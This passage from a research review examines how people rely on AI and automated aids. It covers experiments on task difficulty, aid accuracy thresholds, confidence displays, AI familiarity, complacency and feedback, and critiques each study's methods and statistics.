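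The increase probably overstates how much more the AI misled people on hard items, because when unaided people disagree about a biography, more of them are likely to pick the AI's wrong answer even without seeing its advice. Still, people agreed with the wrong answers more often with the AI than without it at every level of difficulty, including the easiest, so the advice had some effect.

About half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. These explanations reduced agreement with wrong advice on easy biographies, but the benefit disappeared as the biographies became harder (p = 0.039 for the interaction). The researchers suggest that people can use an explanation to check the AI only if they already have a good idea of the answer.

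Feedback is one likely reason the results differ. The ship's navigators saw a score after each problem and could learn where the aid tended to fail, whereas the people who read biographies never learned whether an answer was right. The studies also differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that feedback was the cause.

### How accurate an aid has to be

If people often follow bad advice, there should be some level of accuracy below which an aid does more harm than good. The best-known estimate comes from Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis of research on diagnostic aids. As Hanshu Zhang and colleagues summarise it, people may do worse with an aid than without one if its reliability is below about 70–75%.

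*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* places the threshold at about 75% (d′ = 1.35). It adds that people depend on an aid less as it gets worse, but may still depend on it below the threshold, even if they would do better to ignore it. Wickens and Dixon compare an aid below the threshold to a "concrete life preserver".

The joint-accuracy formula shows that no single accuracy threshold can apply to everyone. The threshold also depends on the number of possible answers. An aid that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss when there are two equally likely answers, but it is very informative when there are 16.

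Hanshu Zhang and colleagues tested an aid well below the threshold. They had 36 students judge as quickly as possible whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. There were four shapes, and the two in the middle were harder to classify. In one session, an avatar above the shape gave suggestions that were right 82% of the time. In another, a different avatar was right 50% of the time, and in a third there was no avatar. Each session had 400 trials, with feedback after each one.

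On hard shapes, participants were 2 percentage points more accurate with the 82% avatar than with the 50% one, and 1 point more accurate than with no avatar. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point difference runs from −0.4 to 3 points, so this experiment does not clearly show that the 82% avatar helped. On easy shapes, the 82% avatar made no detectable difference. The interaction between the aid and difficulty was significant (p = 0.011), but the effects were small.

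Wrong suggestions also did the most harm on hard shapes, where participants were 8 points less accurate after a wrong suggestion than after a right one, compared with 4 points on easy shapes. Participants were clearly less accurate after wrong suggestions from the 82% avatar, but not after those from the 50% avatar. They had apparently learned to pay little attention to the less accurate avatar.

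These figures leave out four of the 36 participants. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50% on hard shapes when the 82% avatar was wrong, because they took this as a sign that the person wasn't engaged in the task. But an attentive person who trusted the avatar too much would also score that low. The exclusion therefore probably removed some of the people who relied on the avatar most, making wrong suggestions look less harmful than they were. It may also have hidden some of the benefit of correct suggestions, since the same people would have gained most from those.

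A second experiment, with another 36 students, mixed the two avatars and the unaided trials at random within each session. The researchers kept all 36 in the analysis, and the benefit was clearer. On hard shapes, participants were more accurate with the 82% avatar than with the 50% one (by 0.80 standard deviations) or with none (by 0.63). On easy shapes, accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

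In discussing this experiment, the researchers say that reliability had no significant effect on speed or accuracy when the avatars were mixed, but their reported tests show clear effects on both (p < 0.001), as well as an interaction between reliability and difficulty on accuracy (p < 0.001). They may have been thinking of a further analysis that separated right suggestions from wrong ones, in which they report no effect of reliability. If so, participants probably treated suggestions much the same whichever avatar gave them, and the better avatar helped because more of its suggestions were right.

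The discussion also says that the second experiment showed no benefit from the aids on hard shapes. This is true only of the researchers' measure of efficiency, which they call a capacity coefficient:

C(t) = ln F_unaided(t) / ln F_aided(t)

F(t) is the share of responses given by time t. If half of the unaided responses and 60% of the aided ones had arrived after 600 milliseconds, C would be about 1.36, and any value above 1 means the aid made people more efficient. Averaged over the whole response time, C was not significantly above 1 in any condition of either experiment. In the first experiment, aided decisions were more efficient on hard shapes than on easy ones, but because the aids slowed people less on the hard shapes. The aids therefore helped people judge a few more hard shapes correctly but did not make them faster.

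The 50% avatar slowed people down in both experiments but had little effect on their accuracy. In the first, the reported differences imply a loss of about 1 point on hard shapes and less on easy ones. In the second, it had no significant effect on accuracy. This is weak evidence against a general threshold of 70–75%, because participants had only one task and received constant feedback, which made it easy to learn to ignore bad advice. People monitoring several things at once or working under time pressure may not be able to do that.

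### AI that is worse than, equal to or better than people

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, compared three levels of AI accuracy. They trained an image classifier for different lengths of time to produce versions that were less accurate than people, about as accurate and more accurate. Each of 132 participants worked with one version and sorted photographs with eight levels of visual noise into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. Participants saw the AI's suggestions and confidence from the start on 192 of the images and classified the other 64 alone. They saw the right answer after every image.

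All three versions of the AI improved participants' performance, and the more accurate versions improved it more. Participants using the weakest version did better than both that version alone and people working without AI, a result called complementarity. An AI that is less accurate than people can therefore still help them, probably because checking a suggestion is often easier than coming up with one. For example, someone who can't identify a blurred object may recognise it as a bicycle once the AI suggests one, and can reject the suggestion if the picture clearly shows a dog.

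The researchers conclude that participants did not show automation bias, because participants often did better than someone who copied the AI's answer every time would have. This rules out complete deference, but participants could still have let the AI replace their own checking on some images. The researchers also note that the task favoured good judgement, because people are experts at recognising everyday objects, and participants had to rate their confidence and received immediate feedback.

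In a follow-up, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, had 135 people classify each image alone before seeing the AI's advice. Some saw only the AI's top answer, while others saw a shade of green for each category that showed how confident the AI was in it. Average accuracy again rose after advice from all three versions. The effect of showing confidence depended on which version people had:

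| AI compared with people | Effect of showing confidence on odds of a correct final answer | Effect on odds of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About as accurate | No significant effect | 41% higher |
| More accurate | 14% higher | 30% lower |

Showing the AI's confidence made people switch answers more often with the weakest AI and less often with the strongest, the opposite of what the AIs' accuracy would justify. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that the weakest AI's confidence was misleading because it matched the AI's accuracy least closely. With the strongest AI, confidence could help people see when to keep their own answer. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the versions differed in both overall accuracy and how closely their confidence matched it.

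Participants also switched more often on noisier images, even though the AI tended to be less accurate on the images that people found hard. This complicates the idea that feedback explains why the ship's navigators relied less on their aid when problems were hard. Some of the extra switching is expected because people and the AI disagree more often when both make more mistakes. People can also see that an image is blurred, and they switched more when they were less confident in their first answer. A navigator may find it harder to notice that two turns are almost equally safe.

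### Looking at advice without following it

People can consult an AI more on hard items without agreeing with it more. In *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, Cao and Huang (2022) tracked the eye movements of 35 people as they worked out what a structure of coloured blocks would look like from above or below. Participants filled in a grid of 16 squares, and the AI's suggestion appeared after they had filled in four. Each person worked with one of three AIs, which got 100%, 97.5% or 49% of the squares right on average. Participants received no feedback.

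The task was much harder from below. In a practice round without the AI, people got 99% of the squares right from above and 49% from below. Seven squares were empty in every correct answer and the researchers supplied one more, so anyone who left the rest of the grid blank would have scored 50%. The weakest AI also scored no better than that.

| AI accuracy | Final accuracy from above | Final accuracy from below |
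|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 98% |
| 97.5% | 98% | 84% |
| 49% | 94% | 75% |

The AI's accuracy seems to matter more for the harder view, as in the experiments with shapes, though the interaction was not quite significant (p = 0.052). Cao and Huang argue that even the weakest AI helped, and some participants said it gave them useful cues about orientation. But the only unaided figure for the harder view comes from a single practice item, so the rise from 49% to 75% could partly reflect practice.

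The people with the 97.5% accurate AI scored only 84% from below, although copying it would have got them nearly all the squares right. Their final answers matched the AI's on 96% of squares from above and 83% from below. Cao and Huang suggest that occasional small errors made these people wary of the AI when they most needed it. However, there were only ten of them, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the people with the perfect AI.

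Participants spent 17% of their viewing time on the AI's suggestion for the harder view and 13% for the easier one, a significant difference. Overall, difficulty did not significantly change how much their final answers agreed with the AI's. The researchers call the link between looking at the suggestion and agreeing with it strong, but the correlation was only 0.19 for each view, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation. Although eye movements can show when people want help, they were a poor predictor of whether people took it in this experiment.

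### Difficulty when the AI's accuracy stays the same

If an AI is less accurate on harder items, it is difficult to tell whether people are responding to the item's difficulty or to the AI's accuracy. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance Using EEG*, avoided this problem by choosing images so that the AI was right on 80% of them at each of three difficulty levels. They analysed data from 34 people, who each saw 240 noisy images with four possible answers. Participants had six seconds to answer alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer.

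Participants also wore an electroencephalography (EEG) cap, which recorded electrical activity in the brain. The researchers estimated mental workload as the ratio of theta wave power at the front of the head, which tends to rise with mental effort, to alpha wave power further back, which tends to fall. An algorithm then sorted each person's images into low and high workload, and its sorting matched the researchers' labels for easy and hard images 79% of the time. Some mismatch is expected, because an image that one person recognises at once may puzzle another.

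The odds of correct self-reliance rather than over-reliance were about a tenth as high under high workload as under low workload (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). Participants under high workload were also no more likely than those under low workload to accept correct advice after a wrong first answer (odds ratio 0.79, 0.55 to 1.10). Difficulty therefore made people worse at telling good advice from bad, rather than simply more willing to follow the AI.

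The way the researchers counted over-reliance probably exaggerates this effect. With four options, the person and the AI can both be wrong but disagree. The researchers counted these cases as over-reliance if the person switched to the AI's answer, but left them out if the person kept their own. Such cases should be more common on hard images, and they can only lower the score for self-reliance. Switching in these cases doesn't reduce accuracy, since the person's first answer was also wrong.

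The accuracy results still show the same pattern. On low-workload images, people were slightly more accurate than the AI, and with its help they were more accurate than either alone. On high-workload images, they were much less accurate than the AI, and even with its help they did not match it. This fits the signal detection benchmark, which predicts that complementarity is easiest when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. Part of the difference would therefore remain even if people were as good at judging advice on high-workload images as on low-workload ones.

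Taken with the collision-avoidance study, this suggests that the effect of difficulty depends on whether the AI also becomes less accurate. Hard items leave people more exposed to the AI's errors if its accuracy stays the same, but people may become more cautious if it gets visibly worse. That caution won't necessarily help them. Pharmer and colleagues' participants steered less safely on hard problems, and those who followed the aid more tended to steer more safely overall.

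### Whether errors on easy items cost more trust

Two AIs can have the same overall accuracy even though one might fail only on problems that people also find hard, while the other fails on problems that people can solve easily. Researchers have long expected the second AI to lose more trust, because people notice the errors and may wonder what else it gets wrong.

In target detection experiments, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that an aid's errors on easy trials undermined trust. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes two later studies with similar results. Papenmeier and colleagues found that people thought a model was less accurate if it made mistakes on items described as easy rather than difficult or impossible. Raux and Dreyfuss found that people gave lower estimates of accuracy after errors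 on easy tasks.

Trust may also depend on whether the person could solve the item alone. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people tried to recognise an image they had seen before, received an aid's recommendation and answered again. They reported their trust after each of 40 trials. Trust fell somewhat more after an error by the aid if the person's first answer had been right, though this difference was only marginally significant. It rose more after a correct recommendation if the person's first answer had been wrong. Errors also lowered trust more than correct recommendations raised it.

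Most of these results concern trust or perceived accuracy, which do not always predict reliance. Anthis and colleagues measured how much people would pay to use an AI. Their 577 participants, all US adults, first watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on 10%, 30% or 50% of them. In half of the conditions it failed on the simplest diagrams, and in the other half it failed on the most complex.

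Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The researchers drew a random price each time. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, and anyone who had bid less did neither. Under this procedure, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them, because a lower bid can't reduce the price they pay but may make them miss a chance they wanted.

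| Errors in ten demonstrations | Average bid |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.21 |

People relied on the tool less after seeing more errors, but the change was fairly small. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstrations, and cared only about average winnings, would bid $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five. Actual bids fell by 6 cents instead of 20. This resembles the slow adjustment to an aid's reliability in signal detection experiments, though the comparison is rough. Success also depended on how well participants wrote instructions, and some may have bid less because they disliked risk.

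Participants bid similar amounts whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams. They bid an average of $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.161, one-sided). This difference was no larger when the tool made more errors. The estimate is precise enough to make a difference of 5 cents, the amount the researchers had decided in advance would be meaningful, unlikely. But the data can't rule out a difference of 2 or 3 cents, which is how much two extra errors lowered bids.

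However, participants' expectations of how useful AI would be to them changed less favourably after errors on easy diagrams (p = 0.036, one-sided), though this would also fall short of significance in a two-sided test. The result is at least consistent with the older findings, and people may think less of a tool without becoming much less willing to use it.

Anthis and colleagues also found a possible exception among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. In this group, those who saw five errors bid roughly 10 cents less if the errors were on easy diagrams. Moderate and heavy consumers of AI content showed no such difference. The analysis was exploratory and covered a small part of the sample, although it corrected for the number of comparisons. Its standard errors are also about as small as those for all 577 people, which suggests that it may have treated several bids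 from the same person as independent. The result is only a reason to test whether familiarity with AI changes how people react to errors.

The researchers explain the main result by distinguishing alignment from clarity. Alignment is how well a tool's pattern of successes and failures matches what the user expected, and clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can and can't do. Calculators are very unlike people because they excel at arithmetic and can do nothing else, but everyone expects this and relies on them without hesitation. A tool that fails on simple diagrams and succeeds on complex ones is poorly aligned with most people's expectations, but its limits can still become clear with enough experience.

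The experiment made the pattern of failures unusually easy to see. The demonstrations ran roughly from easiest to hardest or the reverse, so the failures clustered at one end, and participants then saw a summary of the results. This may have made the pattern about equally clear to both groups, so that they differed only in alignment. In ordinary use, errors are scattered among many kinds of task, and a failure on something simple could leave people much less sure of what to expect. Anthis and colleagues propose testing this by making the pattern harder to detect, for example by having the tool fail on diagrams with unusual characters in their labels.

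An average bid also can't show whether people used the pattern of errors they had seen. The new diagrams were a mix of easy, medium and hard, so someone who had watched the tool fail on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, and still have the same average as someone who had learned nothing. Whether an AI fails on easy or hard tasks could therefore change which tasks people use it for, even if it has little effect on how much they use it overall.

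## Experiments on familiarity with AI and with the particular system

Researchers have mostly studied familiarity with AI in general separately from familiarity with a particular system. Most of the evidence on general AI familiarity comes from one survey experiment, though there are hints elsewhere, such as in the results for a small subgroup of AI novices in Anthis and colleagues' experiment.

### AI familiarity in an aircraft identification task

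Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, followed by ten test rounds. Five test rounds were easier and five were harder, depending on whether respondents had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and how much of the aircraft they could see.

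In most test rounds, respondents gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. They also randomised whether the recommendation was correct. In the remaining rounds, respondents got no advice and could not change their answer.

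To measure AI familiarity, Horowitz and Kahn combined three scores into an index from 0 to 1. How much people had heard or read about AI counted for two-fifths, their experience with programming and AI applications for two-fifths, and a two-question quiz for one-fifth. They expected people with no AI background to distrust the AI, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to fall in between. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little knowledge of a subject overestimate what they know.

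The estimated chance of switching after AI advice followed this curve:

| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having heard or read about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Quiz | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise is better supported than the fall. The published coefficients put the peak at an index of about 0.42, but three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31, so most people were on the rising part of the curve. The coefficients give 16% only for a score of 1. At 0.86, the highest score in the sample, they give about 19%. The unadjusted switching rates also rise and then fall, but they peak at a much lower index, around 0.2. Very few people had the highest levels of knowledge, and only 25 of about 9,000 got full marks on the quiz.

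The model for the combined index uses 26,214 of the 39,903 rounds with AI advice, probably because many respondents skipped questions about their politics or answered "don't know" to questions about AI. If people who knew little about AI were more likely to do so, those who remain at the low end of the index may not be typical of that group.

### What the other effects show

Respondents switched after AI advice 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and 1.7 points more often when the AI was described as extensively tested. Each extra correct answer during practice lowered switching by 1.1 points. The corresponding effects for human advice were similar, at 4.1, 1.6 and 0.8 points.

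The harder rounds always came after the easier ones, so the effect of difficulty could partly reflect fatigue, boredom or growing used to the advice. The researchers could have avoided this by mixing easier and harder rounds.

In Horowitz and Kahn's overall model, switching was also 4.5 points higher with AI advice than without it, but this probably doesn't mean that people preferred the AI to the human analyst. The model has 90,160 observations, but only 80,158 rounds included advice, so it seems to count the rounds without advice as rounds in which people didn't switch. Including those rounds would produce a gap of about 4.6 points even if people switched equally often for both advisers.

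The researchers report that people switched most when the adviser was a well-tested human, but preferred the AI when the adviser was still in training. However, in the regressions, describing the adviser as well-tested or in training had almost the same effect for the human and the AI, so any such reversal would have to be very small.

### Why switching is not the same as over-reliance

The switching rate includes both cases where people corrected a mistake and cases where they gave up a right answer. A lower rate among people who know more about AI could therefore mean less over-reliance, more under-reliance, or both.

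The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so it should have been about 50% accurate, no better than chance, however they described the adviser. Such advice would contradict a person's first answer in about half of the rounds, so someone who always followed it would switch about 50% of the time. A switching rate of 25% therefore means that people switched in roughly half of the rounds where the advice contradicted them, and a rate of 16% means they did so in about a third.

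This was a poor setting for measuring how much reliance was appropriate. Respondents got only 2.65 of five practice rounds right on average, so many of them were close to guessing. Switching in response to random advice doesn't change a guesser's accuracy on average. So although the people at the 25% peak were the most willing to switch, we can't conclude that they relied on the AI too much.

In an appendix, Horowitz and Kahn report that among respondents who scored below 60% in practice, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. They count a switch as accurate if it corrected a wrong answer and inaccurate if it replaced a right one. This measure doesn't count right answers that people kept. It also depends on people's unaided accuracy, since someone who was right only 30% of the time without help and switched at random would score 70%.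 The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that knowing about AI helped people recognise its mistakes.

### Whether the three variables interact

The models in the 2023 paper add together the effects of AI familiarity, task difficulty and the description of the system's competence. They don't test whether these factors change one another's effects, although the experiment included all three and could have been used to do so. Horowitz and Kahn write of "interaction effects", but the term they added is the square of AI background, which lets the effect of AI background vary with its own level but not with difficulty or described competence.

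The variables can still appear to interact when the results are expressed as percentages, because the model estimates effects on odds. Harder rounds multiply the odds of switching by about 1.22 for everyone, which raises a switching rate of 16% by 2.9 percentage points, 20% by 3.4 points and 25% by 3.9 points.

Some of the paper's charts do suggest interactions. The description of the AI had a larger effect on people whose trust in AI was above average. People with perfect practice scores switched about 20% of the time for the well-tested AI and 16% for the other, while those with low scores switched about equally often for both. Perhaps people who can do the task are more selective about whose advice they take, but the researchers don't report a test of the difference.

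A direct test would use only the rounds in which the AI gave wrong advice and the respondent's first answer was right. If respondents were right about half the time, there should be around 10,000 such rounds. Researchers could then test whether the effect of difficulty on over-reliance varied with respondents' AI background, and whether that variation depended on how the AI was described.

### When an AI gets worse during a task

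Knowing one system well can also be a disadvantage if the system changes. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed data from five experiments to see how well people performed when AI advice became unreliable. In one experiment, 100 people chose moves in 30 chess problems with an AI's help. For some participants, the AI gave good advice 80% of the time in the first 20 problems and 20% of the time in the last ten. For the others, it improved from 20% to 80%.

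| Problems | AI's quality in the group where it declined | Good final moves |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 80% | 69.6% |
| 21–25 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 26–30 | 20% | 32.8% |

In the first five problems after the decline, participants did about as well as someone who copied every suggestion would have. They then recovered by 12 points (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 18.8). The moves participants chose before seeing the advice showed no matching change, so the problems probably hadn't become harder.

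Liu measures the loss by dividing performance after the decline by performance before it. This ratio averaged 0.385 over the last ten problems. Of the 48 people whose earlier performance was high enough to analyse individually, only 8.3% got back to at least 90% of it by the last five problems. They might have recovered further with more time, since ten problems is a short period to notice and respond to a change.

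### Isolated wrong advice in art and dermatology

Liu also analysed two experiments in which the AI was right on 19 of 24 cases and wrong on the other five. This is closer to everyday use, where errors occur among mostly good advice. The next table shows participants' accuracy on those five cases before and after the advice, along with two reliance ratios, RAIR (for accepting correct advice) and RSR (for rejecting wrong advice).

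| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 244 non-experts | 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' dermatology experience |
| Right before wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Right after wrong advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Loss | 17.2 points | 7.1 points |
| RAIR | 31% | 10% |
| RSR | 67% | 85% |

The loss was more than twice as large in art than in dermatology, but Liu warns that this comparison is only descriptive because the tasks and the participants both differed. The dermatology participants accepted only a tenth of the correct advice that could have fixed their errors. Their smaller loss could therefore come partly from a general reluctance to change their answers, and not only from professional experience.

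In art, people who did better on the five cases with wrong advice tended to do worse on the 19 with correct advice (a correlation of −0.42). Those who resisted bad advice apparently resisted much of the good advice too. If researchers tested people only on the AI's errors, an interface that simply discouraged them from using the AI would seem to protect them from bad advice.

Task difficulty can also distort this kind of test. In a trip-planning experiment with 258 people, final accuracy after wrong advice ranged from 21% to 72% across six combinations of complexity and uncertainty. But people had been almost as inaccurate before they saw the advice, and their accuracy fell by only 1.6 points on average afterward. After Liu adjusted for initial accuracy, the effect of complexity was no longer significant (p = 0.119). People seemed more vulnerable to wrong advice on complex trips mostly because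 those trips were harder to plan.

### Stated accuracy and analogies

A developer can tell people how accurate a system is if they don't have enough experience with it to know. A study by He and colleagues tested this with 281 people who decided whether to approve ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on seven of the ten. Some participants saw only the advice, others were also told that the AI was 75% accurate, and a third group was given the same figure with an analogy to a Covid vaccine's efficacy, a five-day weather forecast or the punctuality of French trains.

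Neither the figure nor the analogies significantly changed how much people relied on the AI. Final accuracy was 54% without the figure, 55% with it and 48% with an analogy, and the drop with an analogy was significant. Anyone who had copied the AI every time would have scored 70%. In a follow-up, 248 people each saw several analogies, which also did not make their reliance more appropriate.

The researchers suggest that analogies may have drawn attention to the chance that the AI was wrong, while people continued to overestimate their own ability. That is plausible, since 20 people who tried the task without AI in a pilot got only 43% right. A familiar analogy can also bring unwanted associations. One participant distrusted the AI because they distrusted weather forecasts, and another had never taken a French train.

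Stating the AI's accuracy may also have made no difference in the loan experiment because the figure was 75%. He and colleagues describe a dating experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people agreed with the AI in about 75% of final decisions when they saw no accuracy figure. Telling them the AI was 60% or 70% accurate didn't change this, and 90% or 95% raised agreement only to about 80%. The loan experiment tested only one figure, close to the 60% to 70% range that had made no difference before, so it can't show how people would respond to a much better or worse AI.

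Difficulty changed the kind of mistake people made on the loan applications. On the easiest application, 79% of the wrong final decisions came from agreeing with the AI when it was wrong. On the hardest, 66% came from rejecting it when it was right. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because people who would get an easy item right alone can only end up wrong by following wrong advice. The pattern was uneven, and on another very hard application, agreeing with wrong advice accounted for slightly more than half of the mistakes.

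Showing people an AI's confidence in each recommendation may not help them much. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had people choose uninhabited vehicles for missions with automated advice. Greater transparency helped people use the advice accurately, but confidence information did not.

### Learning from an AI's mistakes

Another approach is to let people examine an AI's errors. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) asked 234 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants judged ten reviews, completed a set of eight, and then judged another ten. The AI was right on eight reviews in each set of ten and highlighted the words that had influenced its answer.

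Three of the four groups did a debugging exercise on the middle set of eight reviews. They decided whether the AI's answer was right and corrected its highlights, then learned what they had missed. The fourth group judged the same reviews without feedback.

After the debugging exercise, people's accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When their first answer was wrong, they accepted correct advice less often than before (RAIR fell from 38% to 30%). They were also no better at rejecting wrong advice (RSR went from 64% to 61%). RAIR fell most, from 43% to 29%, in the group that saw the AI's worst examples first. However, the changes did not differ significantly between the four groups, so the exercise may not have caused the decline.

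The exercise also made the AI look less accurate than it was. The AI was right on only four of the eight debugging reviews, so someone who took these as typical would have estimated its accuracy at 50% instead of 80%. Participants already thought it was right on only about 5.8 of every ten reviews. Learning when an AI makes mistakes is useful, but practicing on examples with many mistakes can also lead people to overestimate how common they are. A better exercise might show how often each type of error occurs in normal use.

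Helping people judge their own performance may not be enough either. Liu reanalysed a logical-reasoning experiment in which a tutorial did this. Among people who had initially misjudged their performance, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14. But the tutorial had no detectable effect on accuracy after wrong advice (estimated change −1.4 points, 95% confidence interval −8.9 to 6.0).

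### How using AI changes later use

Experience can also change whether people consult an AI at all. Yu, Cheng and colleagues studied this in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), using tasks that most people could do in a few minutes or less, such as adding numbers or naming Olympic medallists. Their third experiment randomly split 592 people into five groups. Four groups did two easy or two harder tasks, either with a chatbot or alone, and the fifth filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot.

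People who had used the chatbot earlier chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. The gap appeared whether the earlier tasks were easy or hard. Working alone had no detectable effect on later AI use compared with filling in the questionnaire, so the gap came from earlier AI use increasing later use, rather than from working alone reducing it.

Those who had used the chatbot were also less convinced that the later tasks were faster to do alone. Yet people who chose the chatbot for those tasks took about seven seconds longer than those who didn't. Because people made this choice themselves, those who used the chatbot might have been slower to begin with. But in the study's second experiment, which assigned people to use AI or work alone, AI made easy tasks ten seconds slower on average, mainly because of time spent writing prompts and reading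 replies.

Using the chatbot didn't correct people's beliefs about how much time it saves. Someone who uses AI to add two numbers sees that it works but doesn't find out how long the sum would have taken them alone, so they can't tell whether the AI saved them time.

Yu and colleagues suggest that this could create a feedback loop in which AI use leads to more AI use. They tested only the first step of that loop and measured later use immediately, so people may simply have carried on with what they had just been doing. Anyone who entered at least one prompt counted as using AI, including some people who only checked their own answer or ignored the reply. The result is about how often people consult an AI, so it can't show that they would follow more of its wrong advice.

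### Why experience can lead to calibration or complacency

What people learn from using an AI depends on how often it makes errors and how many of them they notice. Suppose that an AI is wrong with probability e, and that the user discovers a share r of its errors and takes the rest for correct answers. The AI will then appear to be right 1 − e·r of the time. The chance of discovering at least one error in n uses, if errors occur independently, is 1 − (1 − e·r)ⁿ. Some invented examples show how much this can vary:

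| Actual accuracy | Errors discovered | Apparent accuracy | Chance of discovering an error in 20 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | All | 80% | 99% |
| 80% | One in ten | 98% | 33% |
| 99% | All | 99% | 18% |
| 99% | One in ten | 99.9% | 2% |

An AI that is wrong a fifth of the time can seem almost perfect to users who miss most of its errors. Users are more likely to miss errors on difficult tasks, though task expertise should help them notice more. Complacency means checking the AI less than its reliability warrants. It can sustain itself because people who check less find fewer errors, as in Biswas's simulation.

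Checking a very reliable system less often can be sensible, since someone who checks 100 outputs from a system that is 99% accurate will find only about one error. But people may check too little when an error would be costly, or fail to resume checking when the system gets worse.

An older experiment shows how much one visible failure can matter. In *Misuse of automation*, a 2010 conference paper, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and the students could check its diagnoses against readings from the system. They had learned to diagnose faults themselves, and the researchers had warned them that the aid was not perfect. If they ordered the wrong repair, a red alarm stayed on, so they knew they had made an error.

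Half of the students saw the aid make an error at the start. All the students then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by an error.

| Earlier experience of an error | Followed the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | After 20 correct ones | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 20.4% |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 4.5% |

The early error significantly reduced the number of students who followed the final wrong diagnosis. Over the long session, students who had seen the early error also checked more of the information they needed (97.4% compared with 92.0%). The number of correct diagnoses had no significant effect, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one.

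Reichenbach and colleagues expected two opposing feedback loops, one in which correct advice builds trust and reduces checking, and one in which errors lower trust and increase checking. The evidence for the second loop is stronger. Among students who saw no early error, trust rose at first but checking didn't decline significantly over time, possibly because they were somewhat complacent from the start.

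More checking would not have prevented every mistake. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information they needed to reject it. Most of the five seem to have looked at it without taking it in. Records of what users click on or look at can therefore make them seem more careful than they were.

*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports a clearer harmful effect of experience. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching automated displays for failures. Their monitoring got worse as the system became more reliable and as they gained experience with it. In part of the research, they watched for a single automation failure over three sessions, so they had very little opportunity to learn from failures.

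Participants also did worse when the displays were more demanding to monitor. In the dissertation *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, Bailey (2004) reports that performance on these harder monitoring tasks continued to decline with experience and for highly reliable systems. This suggests that high reliability, a difficult task and long experience can be a particularly bad combination, although the difficulty here was in monitoring the automation rather than in making the decision unaided.

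The different tasks may explain why experience did more harm here than on the simulated spacecraft. The spacecraft's alarm alerted students when there was a fault to diagnose, whereas the pilots had to keep watching for failures while flying. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Someone with nothing else to do may keep checking a reliable system for longer.

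Few recent experiments give people much opportunity to learn from outcomes. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study had one session, no practice and 30 decisions, and only ten of the 74 gave participants the right answers in any condition. Such experiments mostly measure how people treat an unfamiliar system, and may reveal little about how people treat a system they have used for months.

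Joint performance, relative to the better of the person or the AI alone, tended to be higher in studies with feedback than in those without. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations (95% credible interval −0.01 to 0.69), and 0.60 among studies that also provided explanations (0 to 0.94). An explanation may be more useful when people can find out whether it led them to the right answer. But none of the studies randomly varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

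Berger and colleagues also looked at individual decisions over time in three studies. People learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from. Delayed or unreliable feedback makes such learning harder. For example, to learn from the doubtful mammogram, a reader would have had to remember the AI's prompts for three years.

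## Experiments comparing novices and experts given the same advice

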